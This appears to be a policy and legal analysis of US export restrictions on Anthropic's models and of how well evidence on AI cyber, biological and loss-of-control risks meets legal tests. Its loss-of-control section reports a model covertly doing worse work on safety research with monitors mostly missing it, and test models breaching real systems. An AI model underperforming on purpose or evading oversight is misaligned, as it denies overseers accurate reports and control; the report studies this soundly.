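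On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks" but gave no details. DW reported that he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security problems.

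Anthropic would have had a reason to build the new filter whether the bypass was serious or trivial, so the filter does not show who was right. The comparison with other models is more informative, because if weaker models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger. Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but the Commerce Department published no evidence to rebut it.

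### How an "is-informed" letter works

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence to export something its competitors may still export freely. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides this power. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

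The Secretary of Commerce makes the decision, usually through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency. No judge or outside expert has to approve it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a foreign military-intelligence service will use or obtain an item. The regulation does not specify how likely that must be. Under the precautionary principle, EU officials also decide which risks are unacceptable, but only after a scientific assessment.

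The other ground lets the Secretary impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The statute, as published by govinfo, expressly allows the Secretary to do this by informing a single person. But the government must also allow a period for public comment when it identifies which technologies to control. In their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had done this, what evidentiary thresholds it had applied, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

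An is-informed letter takes effect without a hearing. Under a nearby rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), officials may give notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days.

The order did not closely match the finding that the regulation requires. The regulation covers military intelligence in listed countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also shut out Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner.

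It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export, since the user receives answers but not the weights. Between 2009 and 2014, BIS issued three advisory opinions that treated remote use of software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called *distillation*. That argument may not be enough, according to the Harvard Law Review, because BIS has not treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a technology as a release of it. A judge could decide whether remote use is an export without seeing secret evidence.

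### What a court may review

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges review whether a decision was arbitrary or lacked evidence. Congress excluded export controls from those provisions, with two exceptions (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). Both exceptions concern hearings before the government imposes penalties, so they would not have helped Anthropic challenge the licence requirement.

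The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how little review remains. The Commerce Department had accused a Chinese textile company of using forced labour and put it on a list of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. The regulation required reasonable cause based on "specific and articulable facts", and the company argued that the department had not given any. The court did not examine whether it had. It said it would intervene only if an agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, and it compared such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and four years later he wrote the majority opinion against Anthropic in the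 supply-chain case.

That case was about a list of foreign companies, but the same exclusion covers is-informed letters. So although the government has to find an unacceptable risk, a court will probably not check whether the evidence supports that finding.

In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) expects the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on ambiguous statutes to bring more challenges to the bureau's broad readings of "national security". This may be optimistic, because the ruling interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, including one of the sections that do not apply to export controls, and because the Supreme Court itself quoted the Hail Mary comparison with approval in 2025.

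A constitutional claim has better prospects, because judges rarely assume that Congress meant to bar one. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that made Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, give up wind farms near a US Navy site. The court held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. On that reasoning, Anthropic could have asked for Amazon's report, which was presumably unclassified because a private company wrote it. The government would probably reply that nobody has a property right in future exports and that it had to act at once.

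A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. But officials lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to stop. A developer that can regain access to its market by negotiating has a strong reason not to spend months in court, so the government may never have to defend such a letter.

### Is the voluntary framework a licensing system?

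Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

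The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A developer can calculate whether it has crossed the EU's compute threshold, but it has to ask the US government about a classified one.

Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. In July the administration approved a broad release. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American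 Innovation, a think tank on the right, also calls the arrangement involuntary in practice.

The government's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. OpenAI agreed to the delay and called it a short-term step. Just Security had argued that the president could not create a licensing requirement without a statute.

The government is right about the text of the order. But Lutnick's letter did require a licence, under a separate statute, and other developers saw what happened to Anthropic. One letter and one agreed delay are weak evidence of a permanent system, though they would make any company think carefully before refusing a request. A developer that agrees to a request has no formal decision to challenge, and the executive order gives it no enforceable rights.

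### The essence of the case

EU law sets a minimum for what a government must disclose. ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived in Britain for about 15 years when the UK refused to let him return from a trip abroad. A tribunal dismissed his appeal and gave almost all of its reasons in a secret judgment. In 2013, the CJEU held in *ZZ* (C-300/11) that a state that wants to withhold information must prove to a judge that full disclosure would endanger its security. Even then, it must tell the person the "essence of the grounds" for its decision, but it may withhold the underlying evidence if disclosure could, for instance, endanger lives or reveal how investigators work.

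Hungary resisted this rule for years. Matevžič (2026) reports that immigration officials in *Bukla (C-26/25)* had to follow the security agencies' opinions without knowing the reasons for them. Hungary argued that letting judges read the secret files was enough. The CJEU rejected this in 2022 because a judge's access does not let the person answer the accusation. In 2024 it applied the same minimum to certain residence permits. Hungary's supreme court then had prosecutors inspect the files as well, but still told the person nothing. Matevžič, whose organisation brings such cases, describes the 2026 ruling in *Bukla* as the latest to reinforce the right to know.

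After the 2022 ruling, Hungarian courts ordered officials to disclose the essence of their reasons in similar cases. In several cases, the agencies instead issued new opinions that the person was no longer a risk. The agencies may have been protecting a source, or some of the original assessments may have been weak. In other cases, they disclosed a single sentence naming a suspected crime.

The CJEU takes a similar approach to companies. In 2013 it ruled for Fulmen, an Iranian company that the EU had sanctioned for allegedly supplying equipment to a nuclear site, because the Council had produced neither the evidence nor a summary of it. Lutnick's letter would fail this test. Officials' verbal explanation to Anthropic might come close to the essence of their technical concern, but the company would also need to know why they connected that concern with foreign military intelligence.

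### When a state claims to judge for itself

WTO law is more favourable to governments. In certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations, a state may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. It may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests. The United States and Russia have argued that only the state itself can judge whether it meets these conditions.

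A WTO panel rejected that view in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting trucks and trains carrying Ukrainian goods across Russian territory to Central Asia. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, which could mean armed conflict or a serious international crisis. It left Russia to decide whether the restrictions were necessary, as long as Russia identified its security interests in good faith and the restrictions could plausibly protect them. A state must explain the interest at stake more precisely when the situation is less like war.

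Russia won even though it described the emergency only in general terms. The panel relied on public facts, such as UN resolutions on the conflict with Ukraine. The services agreement has a similar exception, so the United States could try to defend a restriction on AI the same way. A flaw in a model's safeguards would not by itself be an international emergency, so the government would have to point to something like a crisis with China, and would then struggle to explain why it had excluded Canadians. If the United States lost, it might also ignore the ruling. When panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members and so cannot decide the case.

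### What has to stay secret

Officials have a good reason not to publish a working bypass of an AI model's safeguards, because anyone could use it until the developer blocked it. Litigation can also spread a secret, as it did when the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Officials may also need to protect an informant, or a test that developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

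These reasons justify hiding the method, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from the legal basis for the order, a general description of the danger, or the milder steps officials had tried. The need for secrecy also decreases over time. By 30 June, the new filter was blocking the method and Anthropic had described the dispute publicly, so the department had much less reason to withhold its account.

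Withholding evidence from an AI developer is harder to justify than withholding it from a suspected terrorist. The suspect may change his plans if he learns what the police know, whereas the developer needs the details to fix its model. Secrecy is easier to justify if officials suspect the developer itself of sabotage, as the Department of War did.

Letting the developer respond can also make the decision more accurate. Suppose officials receive 100 reports of dangerous bypasses, of which 40 are serious and 60 are trivial. Developers test them all, show that 50 of the trivial ones are trivial, and wrongly persuade officials to dismiss 4 of the serious ones. Of the 46 reports that remain, 36 are serious, so the share of serious reports rises from 40% to 78%. The drawbacks are some delay and four missed dangers, which are a good reason to let officials impose a short restriction while the developer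 responds.

If the details are too sensitive for open court, a judge can hear them in private. British courts use *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected. They generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person. In *A. and Others*, which concerned detained terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights found this inadequate where the open allegations were too general for the detainee to tell the advocate how to answer them. A closed hearing could work better for AI, because some developers have cleared staff who could explain to the judge whether a bypass is serious. Anthropic already had a top-secret facility clearance.

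*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency that would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order. The government would bear the burden of proof, and the order would lapse unless the agency issued a written decision with unclassified findings within 30 days. But the June shutdown lasted only 18 days, so officials could have met the 30-day deadline without publishing anything while the models were offline. Congress could also require a short public statement of reasons at the end of the 72-hour check. In June, that statement would have been due on the 15th, a day before Bloomberg published the letter.

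## Does the evidence on frontier AI meet these tests?

An official who must give reasons for restricting an AI model needs evidence to support them. Governments, researchers and developers produced a great deal of evidence in the second half of 2026, but most of it proves narrower claims than the ones people base on it.

Recorded incidents are the best evidence that a danger is real, because they don't rely on a prediction. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, while testers were evaluating their hacking skills, models built by four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got into real systems outside the tests. This is good evidence that containment failed at four developers, but weaker evidence of the models' skill, since most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The incidents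 also don't show how often containment fails, which depends on how many tests went as planned.

A capability test measures what a model can do in conditions that the testers chose. If the model succeeds, this proves that the means to do harm exist, but not that anyone will use them or that real defences would fail. A failure proves less, since the model may have recognised the test and underperformed, or the testers may not have drawn out its full ability.

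If a model deceives its developer or works around an instruction, that is evidence of a tendency, much like the "disposition" that the CJEU considered in the cases of two men suspected of war crimes. An official would want to know what triggers the behaviour and whether the next version still shows it.

Courts take a company's admissions seriously because firms seldom exaggerate the faults of their own products. AI developers are a partial exception, because warning that a model is too good at hacking to release also advertises the model. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating when it restricted Mythos.

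Surveys and forecasts show what experts believe about the danger. Their value as evidence of the danger itself depends on how the experts reached their estimates, and American judges must examine those methods before a jury hears the estimates.

### When an expert's opinion counts as evidence

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two children born with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human studies. The lower courts excluded their testimony because their methods were not generally accepted.

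The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was too rigid a test. It told trial judges to decide whether an expert's reasoning is reliable, considering whether others can test the theory and have done so, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method produces errors, what standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. The families lost again when an appeals court applied the new test. Four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner*, the Supreme Court let a judge exclude experts who blamed an electrician's lung cancer on industrial chemicals. The experts had relied partly on a study in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses, and the gap between the data and their opinion was too great.

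Testimony that a model solved 60 of 100 hacking tasks should pass this screen, because someone else can run the tasks again. A researcher who testifies that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe will struggle to pass it, because the method behind the estimate has no known error rate. Anyone can check a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about one such day in ten, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the researcher's estimate against.

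Waiting a few years would do little to settle disagreements about the risk. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of five years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 99.5% chance. Five such years would therefore favour the second estimate by only about 1.7 to 1, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 100.

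*Daubert* governs trials in federal court. Judges in California, where four nonprofits are suing AI developers, have a similar duty to keep out speculative expert opinion. Legislatures and agencies can use evidence that would be inadmissible at trial, although a court reviewing an agency's rule will still ask whether the evidence supports the rule. A survey of AI researchers could therefore help justify a statute even if a judge would exclude the survey from a trial.

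### Cyberattacks are rising, but by how much?

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. In late September nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

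The June forecast had a deadline short enough to check, and events since September fit it, so the agencies' later forecasts carry more weight than bare opinion. In early November, NCSC head Richard Horne spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

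The FBI gave a similar account on 5 December, warning that hackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the bureau did not name the hackers or the agencies they had targeted. Days earlier, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had said that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the bureau gave no count of incidents and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

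These reports would be strong evidence that the threat is genuine and present, but much weaker support for restricting the newest models. The NCSC found that attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A developer could therefore argue that better security would achieve more than restricting its next model.

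The spread of one attack tool supports acting before publication. ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's defences, came out in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. By late November, a count of exposed ARTEX control panels had reached 8,427, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Researchers and security testers run some of these panels, so this isn't a count of attackers, but removing the tool from GitHub did not stop people from using it.

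Statistics on software flaws can support either side. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that the share attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%. If the share was also 1.4% in 2025, the number of exploited flaws rose from roughly 670 to 1,400. Even so, a company could cite the stable share as proof that AI has not made attacks more common.

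Other counts show a smaller increase. Cisco's security researchers found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, the annual total would rise by about 67%. So exploitation has probably grown by between a third and 100%, and nobody has established how much of the growth AI caused. In July, Poireault (2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*) reported that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered.

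### What hacking tests add

Whether a government can single out frontier models depends more on capability tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks to judge Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April, was a leap forward. The review distinguished finding a flaw from writing code to exploit it. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

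The evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws was weaker. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the rise may reflect spending. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Whether Mythos outperforms older models matters in law because it affects what a restriction would achieve. If older models find the same flaws, withholding Mythos would not prevent their discovery, though it might still slow their exploitation.

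The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model in simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks, but as Quinn reported, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. That reservation has since weakened. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two models had solved the hardest test range the institute had built, which contained no planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC's own headline, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is stronger than anything the agency had written in November about actual attacks. However, a test range still differs from a real target such as a hospital.

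Four days later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models that nobody outside the companies can use. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods, and wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". According to The Record, the NCSC, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

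On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three agencies, including the NSA, had said in a statement that they found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions. They are compatible if the harm would be grave but nobody can yet cause it, the combination that a strict imminence test handles worst.

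The statement is good evidence that unreleased models can find weaknesses that human experts had missed. It supports testing models before release, because a company that released one without checking might help attackers find the same weaknesses. It is a poor argument for banning the models, because the weaknesses were already in the mathematics and the remedy is to replace the encryption. Both companies plan to do this in their own systems by mid-2027.

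### How much do models help a novice make a weapon?

In May 2025 Anthropic tested whether its Claude Opus 4 model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had the model averaged 63%, about two and a half times as much. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on computer-based biology tasks, where novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without.

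By contrast, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI.

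This trial is the best evidence against the biological risk, but it doesn't show that models are no help. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the chance of success.

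Such a multiplier has a use in court. When the Bendectin case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If something multiplies a risk by *r*, the share of cases that would not have happened without it is

(*r* − 1) / *r*,

which exceeds one half only when *r* is above 2. If 1.4 were the right figure for a whole attack, only about 29% of successful attacks would be due to the model, and a victim who sued the developer could not show that the model had probably caused a particular one. A regulator does not have to meet that standard, because it is trying to reduce the number of attacks and not to explain one. If 100 attempts a year succeeded without AI, the same multiplier would add 40 more.

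The age of the evidence would be a problem for both sides. Opus 4 and the models in the laboratory trial are well over a year old. An Advocate General recently advised that evidence against a supplier must be current, and the same reasoning would apply equally to a company that cited an old trial as proof that its new model was safe.

Developers' own decisions are also evidence. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Two months later, OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These decisions prove that informed people with a commercial reason to do less thought the risk worth guarding against, but not that the risk exists. Courts should be careful about treating a safeguard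 as an admission of danger, because developers would then have a reason to add fewer. For a similar reason, US evidence law generally bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault.

### Loss of control

In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, such as carrying out long plans and evading oversight. There is now some evidence for each of the conditions they named, but its quality varies.

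The evidence on long tasks is the most systematic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this figure had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks. A forecast like this is much better evidence than a bare probability of catastrophe, because METR can check it against each new model. But most of the tasks involve software, and a model that can work unsupervised for a week doesn't necessarily resist being stopped.

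OpenAI supplied the best evidence about tendencies. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), it disclosed that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Researchers gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to improve AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. An earlier model showed essentially no gap, and the company could not find the exact cause.

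A court would find this persuasive, because the comparison was controlled and the company had little to gain by publishing it. It proves that a model can conceal poor work from the people checking it, but not that the model wanted power. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. For a regulator, the monitors' failure may matter more than the motive, since there is now published evidence that monitoring can fail, which matters for any developer that relies on it to keep a model under control.

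Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. In an American trial, the article would normally be *hearsay*, a statement made outside court by someone who cannot be cross-examined about it. An employee's statement about their own work is usually admissible against the employer, but someone would first have to prove who made it. The article would be more useful to a regulator deciding what to ask for, because the European Commission can demand documents under the AI Act without proving that the employees are right.

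Forecasts of catastrophe are the weakest part of the case. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

The wording of the question affects the answer too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI was 5%. When the question specified that humans would be unable to control the systems, the median was 10%, even though this outcome is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely.

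The tournament does provide a track record on the speed of AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to discount confident predictions that dangerous abilities are far away, but is little evidence of how likely those abilities are to end in disaster.

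### Three dangers, four tests

No court has applied any of these tests to the three scenarios, so the ratings below are this report's own. They cover only whether the danger is well enough established, not whether a particular restriction would be proportionate. The foreseeable-threat column uses the CJEU's looser wording for national security. The last column assumes a US statute that requires a significant risk, as the workplace-safety law in the benzene case did.

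| Scenario | Public-security test | Foreseeable threat | Precautionary principle | US significant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cyberattack on critical services | **Arguable.** Attacks are under way, but little evidence ties them to the newest models | **Met.** Officials have recorded attacks, and tests show rapidly growing ability | **Met.** Tests and incidents support the risk | **Met.** Attacks on critical sectors are occurring, and an agency may make cautious assumptions about how much AI adds |
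| Biological weapon made with a model's help | **Not met.** The laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices | **Arguable.** Models help with planning, but there is little public evidence about who would attack | **Met.** Controlled trials support one link in the chain, and the harm of a pandemic is not in doubt | **Arguable.** An agency could estimate the risk, but the plausible range includes no effect |
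| Loss of control | **Not met.** The incidents so far were contained, and the feared systems may not exist yet | **Arguable.** Abilities are growing and monitors have failed, but the path to catastrophe is disputed | **Arguable.** There is evidence for several links, but not that people would be unable to regain control | **Not met.** Nobody has an estimate with a tested method behind it |

The cyber row concerns attacks that would seriously disrupt a hospital network or a power company. For an attack that killed people on a mass scale, the evidence would not meet the public-security test, and whether it met the American test would be arguable at best, because no recorded attack comes close to that scale.

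The rating for precaution against loss of control is the hardest to defend. Someone could reasonably mark it as met, since the antibiotics ban was upheld on an incomplete chain of evidence. But doctors already knew what happened when an infection resisted treatment, whereas with AI the missing evidence is of the catastrophe itself. A test in which a model kept operating despite its developer's serious efforts to stop it would change this rating, and probably the foreseeable-threat rating as well.

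The biological ratings could change sooner. If researchers repeated the laboratory trial with current models and twice as many people finished with AI as without it, the public-security rating would become arguable. A larger trial that found no difference would make the significant-risk rating hard to defend.

### The dispute over waiting

Waiting until the evidence meets more of these tests can also do harm, which is the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. Cybersecurity gives some idea of how much harm. foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms in 2025 and cited real incidents a year later. A government that waited that year got much better evidence, and any harm done in the meantime was survivable. Waiting would be a worse policy if the first clear evidence of a danger might be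 an epidemic.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI causes delay. They compare this demand to the way tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to hold off regulation. The existing evidence is also skewed, because companies decide what to disclose about their models and researchers study harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Evidence of a new kind of harm may therefore be missing only because nobody was in a position to collect it. They propose regulating first to obtain information, for instance by requiring developers to register models, report incidents and keep records that outsiders can examine.

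The tobacco comparison is a fair warning about motives but a weaker argument about AI. When cigarette makers were manufacturing doubt, epidemiologists already had strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas the uncertainty about loss of control is mostly real. The point about skewed evidence is stronger, and it explains why a developer should not benefit from a gap in the evidence that it could easily have filled.

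Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, object to a different shortcut, which is basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is to derive the probability from a theory, as physicists might, but no such theory of AI exists. The third is personal judgment, which produces a number that looks more precise than the intuition behind it, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging unique and improbable events.

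Their objection defeats any policy whose justification depends on a precise probability. The calculation that a ban costing $50 billion a year would be justified at a 4% annual chance of a million deaths, but not at 0.01%, is useless if nobody can distinguish 4% from 0.01%. The objection does not defeat policies that make sense across the whole range, such as incident reporting and outside testing, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such policies. The two groups of critics therefore differ more in tone than in substance, because the information rules that Casper and colleagues want do not depend on a probability of extinction.

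They would disagree about whether to take an expensive measure before the information is available. Someone who thinks catastrophe could come within two years has reason to accept much weaker evidence than someone who expects decades of warning. The forecasting record does not show which of them is right.

### Making the developer argue that a model is safe

A government could also make AI companies responsible for producing the evidence. In a *safety case*, the company argues in a structured document that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe unless the argument convinces them. Regulators adopted the method for industries such as energy and petrochemicals after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s showed that a company could follow every design rule without thinking hard about what might go wrong.

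*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective, the argument that the developer has met it, the evidence for that argument, and the conditions under which it holds. In its example, the objective is that the system has less than a one-in-10-million chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, and supports this with test results, reports from outside testers, and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release. If improvements exceed the forecast, the developer has to prepare a new case.

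An AI system with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing a million people would exceed that limit a thousandfold. But it is very hard to show that a system is below the limit. By a standard statistical rule, 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in *n* trials requires about 3*n* trials without it. Directly showing that the annual risk is below 1 in 10 million would therefore take about 30 million system-years without a disaster.

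Other industries have limits like this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US rule that failures which would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Checking this directly would take three billion hours of flying, so engineers test the parts, count how many would have to fail together, and calculate the failure rate from that. AI researchers have no comparable way to break a model into parts with known failure rates. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, using a limit on risk only to help decide where to set them.

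It is also getting harder for developers to argue that their models lack dangerous abilities. Once models have solved the hardest government test range, a developer can't credibly argue that its model is too weak to help hackers. It would instead have to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to establish this reliably for much more dangerous systems. A law that required a complete safety case for such a system might therefore effectively ban it.

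Critics of safety cases worry more about the opposite result, that a persuasive document gives false assurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that errors in the safety case had hidden the danger that caused the fire, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. An AI developer that writes its own safety case is also tempted to assume its system is safe, and has a commercial deadline to meet. Reviewers would need the expertise and access to challenge the developer's case.

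The main legal question is who bears the burden of proof. Given the present uncertainty, a regulator that has to show that loss of control is a significant risk will fail, and so would a developer that had to show that the risk was acceptably low. In most legal systems, only a legislature can shift the burden to developers for a whole class of products, as legislatures have done for medicines and pesticides.

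Heron is the hypothetical model that raised novices' success at planning a virus from 20% to 60%. Under the change, its developer could no longer argue that the model gives no dangerous help. The developer could cite the laboratory trial as evidence that planning is not the main obstacle, but it would have to explain why a trial of mid-2025 models applied to Heron. It would also have to pay skilled people to try to break the safeguards, which it did not do in its own experiment.
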